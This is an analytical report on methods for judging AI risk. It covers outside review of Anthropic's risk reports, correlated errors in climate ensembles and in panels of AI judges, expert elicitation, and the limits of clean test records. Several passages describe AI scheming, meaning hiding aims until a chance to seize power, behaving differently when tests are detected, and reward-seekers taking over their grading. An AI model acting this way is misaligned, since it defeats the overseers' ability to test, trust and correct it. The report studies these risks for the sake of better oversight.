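METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion without accepting the rest of its argument because the models' capabilities were limited, but that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. It also requires someone to establish what the models cannot do. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects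 lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the existing trend. The tasks did not directly measure covert capabilities, which may be even harder to put an upper limit on because a model could hide them.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. They led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not change their view of the overall risk, which depended mostly on capability. But someone with only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring, which will matter most once the models are capable enough to do serious harm.

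Access to private material also made a difference in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

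Outside reviewers have also found simpler mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

### What stands in the way

Commercial secrecy makes it hard for others to check an independent assessor's work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and mention important evidence that it was not allowed to discuss, but readers have to trust its judgement. The weapons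 laboratories keep more secrets than AI companies do, but the government that receives their findings can also see the evidence.

A company that tests a rival could exaggerate the rival's failures to win customers, or understate them in the hope that the rival will do the same in return. The quarrel over the replacement warhead suggests that rivalry can cause trouble even between laboratories with the same funder.

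Reviewers also have little time. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (METR, 2026). It ran a few of its own tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also edit the published summary. The two W76 teams, by contrast, had years to study one warhead with a fixed design. By the time METR's review of the August risk report appeared, Anthropic had released a successor to Mythos 5.

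Two laboratories that share methods can also make the same mistake. If both test a model in simulated offices, and the model behaves differently when it detects a simulation, both could wrongly predict how it will behave in a real office.

### Proposed remedies

Since October 2026, Anthropic has given six METR employees much the same access as its own risk staff, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold shares in the company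 they evaluate or depend on it financially.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed the ties, and its criticisms of Anthropic suggest that they have not made it uncritical. The lack of authority is a more serious weakness. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators working inside large banks, but those regulators have legal powers, while METR can only report what it finds.

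Evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, said Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). One evaluator could at least apply the same methods to several companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot study in which METR tried this with AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

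Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to concentrate on auditing, because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, independent scientists could contribute, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent.

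Published evidence might also help rivals build more capable models, but investigators can often leave out the sensitive details. For example, when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, it published an account of its methods but not the prompts it had used. Leaving them out is harder when the risk is that AI is accelerating research, because the best evidence of danger may also show competitors how to speed up their own research.

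Companies could instead exchange findings privately, as the weapons laboratories have done since 2008. A team from one company would assess another company's model and report only to the chief executive of the company being assessed, so neither company would be embarrassed in public. Cotra reports that people who tried to share evidence privately between AI companies found it very difficult, and that companies face social and legal barriers to giving competitors detailed information. A chief executive could also ignore a private warning, whereas the head of a weapons laboratory has to pass on a summary of the red team's findings.

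A law modelled on section 2525 would remove the company's choice. It could give a second team the right to see all the data, do its own calculations and run its own experiments. Companies would reasonably object to letting a competitor see their trade secrets, so a government institute might have to take Livermore's role. To study how training affects a model's propensities, the institute would need enough computing power to train models itself, which would be expensive. It would also need experts, and if it hired most of them from the companies it was checking, they might share those companies' assumptions.

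Livermore can put established physics into its own code and calculate how a Los Alamos warhead would perform in an explosion that nobody is allowed to set off. A second AI laboratory, even a well-funded one, could repeat the first one's experiments and try new ones, but it could not yet make a comparable calculation for the critical regime because there is no accepted theory of how models behave.

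## Agreement among models that share their errors

Climate scientists cannot wait until 2100 to find out which of their models is right, so they run a set of models, called an *ensemble*, on the same problem and compare the results. Research centres around the world simulate the same emission paths for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the results in its reports. The models approximate clouds and other small-scale processes in different ways, so the spread of results gives some idea of the structural uncertainty.

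*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) says scientists hope that agreement between models means a result is robust and, more ambitiously, that the share of models predicting an outcome approximates its probability. Both hopes require the models to be independent estimates, but nobody designed the ensemble to ensure this. It contains the models that research centres had the money and interest to submit.

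*Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues) reports that most centres submit only their best model. The ensemble therefore collects best guesses and may omit extreme possibilities that nobody has ruled out. The spread can also depend on which centres took part. In an earlier round of CMIP, projected warming by 2100 seemed more uncertain for two lower-emission paths than for the highest one, the opposite of what scientists expected. This happened because fewer models had simulated the highest path.

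### The effective number of models

Suppose each of *n* models has an error of typical size σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always match. The variance of the error in the models' average (the square of its typical size) is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the models were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The effective number of independent models is therefore

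n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent models. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
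| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Real ensembles behave much like this. Knutti and colleagues averaged the models' simulations of present-day temperature and found little improvement after five to ten models. They calculated that about half the typical error would remain even with an infinite number of models of the same quality. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.25 and at most four effective models.

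Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, got a similar answer by comparing 24 models' errors in 35 climate quantities. The ensemble provided only as much information as three or four independent models. When they subtracted the error pattern common to the whole ensemble, the number rose to 7.5 or 9, depending on the method. Even then, they estimated that a twenty-fifth model would add only 1 to 1.5 per cent more information.

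Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models share no flaws. Two perfect climate models would produce realistic natural fluctuations, such as El Niño, but not in the same years as the real ones. Each model's error in a given year would be its own fluctuation minus the real one. Because both errors contain the same real fluctuation, their correlation would be 0.5. As Abramowitz and colleagues explain, averaging over long periods can reduce this effect, but some natural fluctuations may last longer than the records.

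### Family trees and weights

Models often share errors because they descend from the same earlier models. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) reports that most models in a new CMIP ensemble were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some also contained ideas and code from other models. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, 2023) traces the code of 167 models and sorts them into 12 main families. Models in the same family often respond similarly to greenhouse gases. Two models that share even one major component, such as the ocean or the atmosphere, produce measurably closer results.

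Scientists can respond by giving more weight to models that reproduce past climate well, and less to models that closely resemble others. But Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which ensembles chosen only for accuracy could do worse than ensembles chosen at random. Weighting models by family, as Kuma did, partly reconciled two generations of CMIP that had disagreed about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Some of that disagreement may therefore have come from differences in how many models each family submitted.

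Scientists can test the weights they give to different climate models by treating one model as the real world. They set the weights using that model's simulated twentieth century, then check the weighted forecast against its simulated twenty-first. In one such test, choosing models by their average temperature improved the forecast, but choosing them by their temperature trend improved only the match with the past. The method cannot reveal an error that every model shares, because the model standing in for the real world has it too.

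### Emergent constraints

An *emergent constraint* uses the disagreement between models. Suppose models with larger natural swings in global temperature also have a higher *climate sensitivity*, the long-run warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide. Scientists could then measure the real swings and use the pattern across models to estimate the real sensitivity.

A few dozen related models can show a pattern that does not hold in nature. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, 2020) examined 11 published constraints using the next generation of models, CMIP6. The new ensemble had more models with high sensitivity, but the measurable quantities that should have predicted this had not changed to match, which suggested that new feedback processes were at work in the models. Schlund also notes an earlier test of five constraints, in which only one held up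 in models that its creators had not used. *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024) investigated why the constraint from temperature swings worked for CMIP5 but not for CMIP6.

Schlund concludes that a constraint should rest on a physical mechanism that scientists can verify independently. The same advice applies to the correlation of 0.84 that Huang, Zhang and colleagues found between 13 AI models' test scores and their failures in longer simulations. That correlation comes from a small group of related systems, and it might not hold if the next generation has a new mechanism.

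### The dispute over hot models

About 20 per cent of CMIP6 models have a climate sensitivity of 5°C or more, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Climate Foresight in *The "hot model" problem*. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC combined models with observations to produce what it called assessed warming, rather than simply averaging these "hot" models with the rest. Hausfather and colleagues urged other researchers to do the same in *Climate simulations* (2022). This is awkward for researchers who study local floods or heatwaves, because they need a model's full daily output as well as a corrected global temperature, as Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected in the letter *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*.

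Later evidence has also cast doubt on the models that predict the least warming. Satellite measurements show that the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off has widened since 2001. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance*, found that these low-sensitivity models fail to reproduce this trend.

In August 2026 Gergana Gyuleva's team at ETH Zurich reported that natural variability had held down warming between 1981 and 2014, the period earlier researchers had used to grade climate models. After correcting for this and adding a satellite test, the team estimated the short-term warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 2.25°C, with a range of 1.9 to 2.6°C. The IPCC's best estimate was 1.8°C, with a range of 1.2 to 2.4°C.

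Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say*, goes too far in concluding from this that the discarded models were right. The hottest models give almost 3°C on this measure, which is above the new range. Gyuleva also wants confirmation from other evidence. The ice-age simulation still counts against the hot model CESM2, since it did not depend on recent temperatures. But the episode is a warning against rejecting a model for fitting one period badly when that period may have been unusual.

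### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress can share data as well as assumptions. Many extrapolate the same few records, such as METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. These two include many of the same AI models and weight programming and mathematics heavily.

Suppose 20 forecasters use one of these records to predict when AI will be able to do a certain job. Each forecaster's own choices, such as which curve to fit, typically add an error of one year. The record also omits part of the job, which typically adds an error of two years, in the same direction for all of them. The correlation between their errors is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 2²/(2² + 1²), or 0.8, so the 20 forecasts give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

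The forecasts would differ from their average by only about a year. Someone who assumed they were independent would expect the average to be wrong by 1/√20 years, or less than three months, but its typical error would be about two years. The spread can't be used to estimate the shared error, because that error moves every forecast by the same amount.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of its records of AI capabilities to explore uncertainty about the shape of the trend, but all eight curves in each set relied on the same record. Pretraining loss is more independent evidence. It broke from its trend in 2026 while the two broad capability indices did not, which led METR's researchers to distinguish progress in predicting text from progress in reasoning at length.

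The AI forecasts in an ensemble should also differ in structure. One might assume that AI research increasingly speeds itself up, another that shortages of chips or electricity will slow it down, and a third that the recent surge came from a backlog that will run out. Fitting more curves to the same record would not cover these possibilities.

### AI models as judges of other AI models

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade, monitor and train other models, but even a panel of models from several companies may not provide independent opinions, because its members can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the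 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Models from the same developer tended to agree more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

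CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two unrelated models that each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right should agree about 65 per cent of the time, because they would both be right on 64 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1 per cent. If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 would mean they agreed no more often than their accuracy implies, and 1 would mean they always agreed. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

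Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after correcting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 per cent to 41. In a separate comparison of 130 models, mistakes became more similar as capability rose. If that continues, AI judges will share more blind spots just as people become less able to check their work.

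Two later studies calculated how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models, including a panel of three leading ones (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), choose the better of two responses.

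| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for independent judges. The panel was no better than its best member, except on one dataset, where the difference of 0.2 percentage points was within the noise.

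In Hossain and colleagues' study, mixing strong and weak models added independent information but did not always improve decisions. On a general benchmark, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the mixed panel. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent. The average correlation can also be misleading, because if a few judges share a weakness that the others lack, the average may fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

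These researchers could measure the correlations because they already had trusted answers. A developer who asks a panel of judges whether a new system would misuse real power has no such answers, and the judges' errors might be more correlated on that question than on ordinary ones. The judges could also all tend to let misconduct pass, which a test of accuracy on ordinary questions would not detect.

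### A diverse ensemble of theories

An ensemble of theories about how AI systems behave would need to differ in the mechanism each theory proposes. It might begin with these four:

| Theory | What determines behaviour | If the model became convinced that nobody would grade it | If it had a real chance to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable character | A character learned in training | It behaves as before | It declines, if its character is good |
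| Reward-seeking | What it expects its grader to reward | It stops following the grader's preferences | Uncertain; it might seize control of the grading |
| Scheming | Aims that it hides while it is weak | It may still behave well, in case this is a trick | It acts once success is likely enough |
| Local habits | How closely a situation resembles training | It changes little on familiar tasks | Unpredictable, because training contained nothing similar |

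Experiments give some support to three of these theories. Training on ethical advice improved Claude's conduct in very different situations, as we would expect if it had a stable character. OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training, and Anthropic has found that attempts to shape Claude's character often work only in narrow contexts. Nobody has confirmed a naturally occurring schemer, but a successful one would be hard to find. A single model could also fit different theories in different situations.

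Researchers could follow the example of the climate ensembles to assemble such a collection of theories. Someone would have to commission theories that few researchers currently favour, because an open invitation would mostly attract researchers' best guesses. Five versions of the reward-seeking theory should count as roughly one theory. The teams developing the theories should also draw on different evidence, such as behaviour, internal activations and the course of training, and register their predictions before each experiment.

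If all the theories predicted that a system would behave safely, their agreement could somewhat reassure a decision-maker, but they might still share a mistaken assumption, for example about the system's capabilities. Disagreement would be more useful if a safe experiment could distinguish the theories. Researchers can partly test how a model behaves when it believes nobody will grade it, but they cannot safely test what it would do with a real chance to seize power.

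When no safe experiment can settle a disagreement between theories, averaging their predictions can hide how much the result depends on one of them. Suppose the four theories put the chance of a catastrophic misuse of power at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 50 per cent. The average is about 13 per cent, almost all of it from the last theory. To bring the overall risk below 0.1 per cent, a decision-maker would have to give that theory a weight of less than 0.2 per cent, and choosing that weight is a matter of expert judgement. Alternatively, the decision-maker could look for an action that is acceptable under all four theories, such as granting only access that people can reliably take back.

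A model's good behaviour in tests is very little evidence against the scheming theory, because the theory also predicts good behaviour in any test that the model recognises. Such results therefore justify only a small reduction in the theory's weight, whereas researchers could discount hot climate models for warming more than the recent record.

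## Structured expert judgement where theory is silent

When no experiment can settle how much weight each theory deserves, someone still has to choose the weights. *Expert elicitation* is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements. Seismologists adopted strict rules for it after two large studies in the 1980s used experts to estimate earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States and produced significantly different results. The experts within each study also differed significantly.

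### The SSHAC procedure

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its procedure in 1997 as *Recommendations for PSHA*. The current version is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

The procedure separates roles that scientists usually mix. A *proponent* argues for a particular model and defends it. A *resource expert* describes a set of data without recommending how to use it. *Evaluators* weigh all the data and models impartially, and normally the same people then act as *integrators*, who build a model of the hazard that includes its uncertainty. An evaluator may temporarily act as a proponent if everyone present knows it, and some who did so ended up recommending that nobody adopt their own model. A separate panel reviews the work from the start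 and judges whether the integrators have justified their choices, whether or not the panel agrees with them.

The integrators aim to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its outer limits. USGS (2009) had earlier applied the same three words to the "informed technical community", which sounds more like a survey of opinion. Integrators may now leave out a model that has supporters if they explain why in writing. The Commission tells them not to give an indefensible model a tiny weight just to look inclusive.

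There are four levels of study:

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none | At least two reviewers |
| 2 | A small team | The team contacts them individually | Reviewers also comment on a preliminary model |
| 3 | Larger teams, usually one for earthquake sources and one for ground shaking | Proponents and resource experts attend workshops | About four to seven reviewers, who also question the teams at a workshop |
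| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each building its own model | As at level 3 | As at level 3 |

At level 4, a facilitator combines the separate models, often with equal weights. The Commission considers levels 3 and 4 equally good at giving a regulator confidence.

The Commission also warns about anchoring, the habit of staying too close to the first number seen. If a company has already chosen a reactor designed for a certain strength of shaking, experts may drift towards a model that keeps the hazard below that level. Organisers therefore show early results only as ratios to a reference case, so nobody can tell whether the site looks safe.

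The Commission admits that "there is no quantitative test" of whether a team has captured the right range, so confidence in the result has to come from how carefully the team followed the procedure.

### A logic tree with two branches

Integrators record their judgements in a *logic tree*. Each fork is a question on which defensible models differ. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to 1.

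Suppose a team wants the yearly chance that shaking will exceed what a reactor can withstand. On one branch, the segments of a nearby fault always break separately, and the chance is 1 in 10,000. On the other, they can break together, and it is 1 in 1,000. The team gives the branches weights of 0.8 and 0.2:

(0.8 × 0.0001) + (0.2 × 0.001) = 0.00028

The average is about 1 in 3,600, and 71 per cent of it comes from the branch the team thought less likely. Without that branch, the average would be 1 in 10,000. Official forecasters made roughly this omission before the Tohoku earthquake. The team should also report the branches separately, because neither model predicts 1 in 3,600. Real trees have many forks, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. If a second fork had branches weighted 0.6 and 0.4, the most likely path would have a weight of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.

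### Cooke's performance weights

SSHAC integrators choose weights by argument, whereas Roger Cooke's Classical Model bases them on the experts' track records. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the method. Experts answer the questions of real interest and also *seed questions* from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

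The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible the expert's hits and misses would be if the stated probabilities were right. An expert with well-calibrated ranges should miss about one question in ten, and would miss five or more out of ten about 0.16 per cent of the time. Very wide ranges would avoid misses, so the second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts below an accuracy cut-off get no weight. If one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness, and another scores 0.05 and 2, the products are 0.5 and 0.1. The first expert gets 83 per cent of the weight, despite giving wider ranges.

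Researchers can rarely check the answers to the real questions, so Colson and Cooke set the weights using about 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended this to 42 of 49. The advantage came from narrower ranges, although equal weighting was slightly better on statistical accuracy, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43.

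Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts' differences were just luck, by shuffling answers among the members of each panel to create artificial experts. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95 per cent of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, when only two or three such results would be expected from luck alone.

Critics have found weaknesses in this evidence. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an early comparison across 45 studies judged the method by its own scoring formula, and on the same questions that had set the weights. Holding back some questions for testing solves the second problem. A large analysis cited by Colson and Cooke eases the first, because in it the true value was closer to the performance-weighted middle estimate 74 per cent of the time. Sample size is a harder problem. Bolger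 and Rowe, whose criticism appears in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, whereas many studies use about ten seed questions.

Seed questions may also share a cause, so one unexpected event can make many of an expert's answers inaccurate. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that 18 to 21 questions in three social-science studies provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, a test meant to reject 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68 per cent. Only 133 of the 516 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data passed that test, and some of the others may have failed because of a single such event.

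### What experts have forecast about AI

The largest surveys of AI researchers show how much the wording of a question affects forecasts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116.

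In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) debated from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence" over those months.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

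| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Faster progress in language models explains all four failures, so they are not independent. Across all the resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that trends would continue, but taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

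The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for April and May. In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

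Short-term forecasts were already going out of date while the survey was still open. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The best model's actual figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes three days before the survey closed.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them. Experts disagree much more about catastrophe. A separate project brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent.

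Even careful organisers can misread the answers. In the panel's first report, they treated predictions of how other panellists would respond as predictions of what would happen. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid progress" may personally think rapid progress almost impossible, or almost certain. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* described the mistake, and the institute corrected its report.

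Risk models need such estimates as inputs. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that a cyberattack succeeds by multiplying the chances for each stage. They want formally elicited estimates to replace their illustrative numbers. Multiplication compounds an error that is shared across stages. If experts give each of five stages a 40 per cent chance of success, their estimate for the whole attack is about 1 per cent, but if the true figure for each stage is 60 per cent, the attack's chance of success is nearly 8 per cent.

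### Whether the methods transfer to AI

Seismologists may disagree about whether two fault segments can break together, but they accept the same earthquake records and measurements of plate motion, and they can put either answer through the same calculation. AI researchers may disagree about what counts as evidence. Someone who expects a model's trained character to persist will find years of good behaviour in tests reassuring, while someone who suspects scheming will not. Integrators could follow every SSHAC rule and still have no agreed way to decide which view is defensible. Two competent teams might exclude different branches and produce estimates as far apart as those of the sceptical and concerned groups, repeating the problem of the 1980s on a larger scale.

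The difference is one of degree, since seismologists could not agree on a model for the Nankai Trough either. Some of the SSHAC rules would help even without a shared framework. An AI company with a launch date has a stake in the result, much like a power company that has already chosen its reactor. Evaluators could judge the evidence about a model without knowing which result would allow its release, and reviewers from outside the company could check their written reasons.

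Cooke's method would need seed questions that identify who understands the critical regime. Skill at forecasting benchmarks does not seem to identify those people. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk, so it gives little reason to trust either the worried forecasters or the unworried ones. This is weak evidence, because the 38 questions covered many subjects and a simple rule could match individual forecasters on them. More of the tournament's questions are due to resolve in 2030.

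Questions about how often the next model will break rules would be closer to the subject, but Colson and Cooke's tests show only that performance carries over between seed questions in the same study. Theories that make identical predictions about misconduct in tests can disagree about what a model would do with real power, so an expert could predict the first very accurately and still be wrong about the second. The 22 participants looked for short-term questions that would settle their dispute. They expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

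Critics often say that elicitation turns ignorance into numbers. Defenders of elicitation reply that it aims, in words quoted by Research Outreach, to "quantify uncertainty, not to remove it from the decision process". Refusing to give numbers would not remove judgement, because a company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable even if nobody wrote down a probability. Writing the estimate down makes it easier for others to challenge.

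That is a good reason to record experts' judgements and the arguments behind them, but not to treat the average as a measurement. With equal numbers from the concerned and sceptical groups, the average estimate of the risk would be about 10 per cent, which is neither group's view. With three sceptics for every concerned participant, it would be about 5 per cent.

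## What evidence should be enough for an untestable prediction

A decision-maker who distrusts the experts' average might prefer to count test results. This gives a firmer number, but it supports only limited conclusions.

### How far a clean record goes

Suppose a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*. It will pass *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

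(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety specialists call the approximation the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces in the medical literature to 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials. After 100 clean trials, the exact bound is 2.95 per cent and the approximation is 3 per cent.

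The rule requires three million trials without a failure to support a limit of one failure in a million, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails. If each trial were a month-long project, three million trials would take 250,000 years of model time.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial found none. If an AI developer's graders catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

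The hardest assumption to meet is that the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will face. Suppose a model performs a billion tasks a year, and ten of them give it a real chance to seize power. A random sample of three million tasks would have only a 3 per cent chance of including one of the ten, and developers could not safely add such tasks to the trials deliberately.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also warns that a model might be scheming. If it is, three million trials without a failure would put an upper bound only on how often it misbehaves when it has nothing to gain. When it has a real opportunity, its failure rate could still be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

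### Confirmation without verification

Earth scientists had a similar argument in the 1990s, when governments wanted "verified" computer models of nuclear waste sites. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Verification in this sense is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the description can affect the result.

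"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" gives an example in which a writer says: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the writer's mother has died. The statement was sincere but incomplete. On another day the visitor finds the writer at home and concludes that it is raining, but the writer may have stayed in even though the weather was good. Scientists make the same mistake when they infer that a model is true because its predictions match the data.

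Models of natural systems are open because they need assumptions and measurements that are never complete. A groundwater model depends on how easily water passes through the rock everywhere on the site, but geologists can measure this only where they drill, and drilling enough holes to be sure could change the flow. Different models can also fit the same data, and two mistakes in one model may cancel each other out without anyone noticing.

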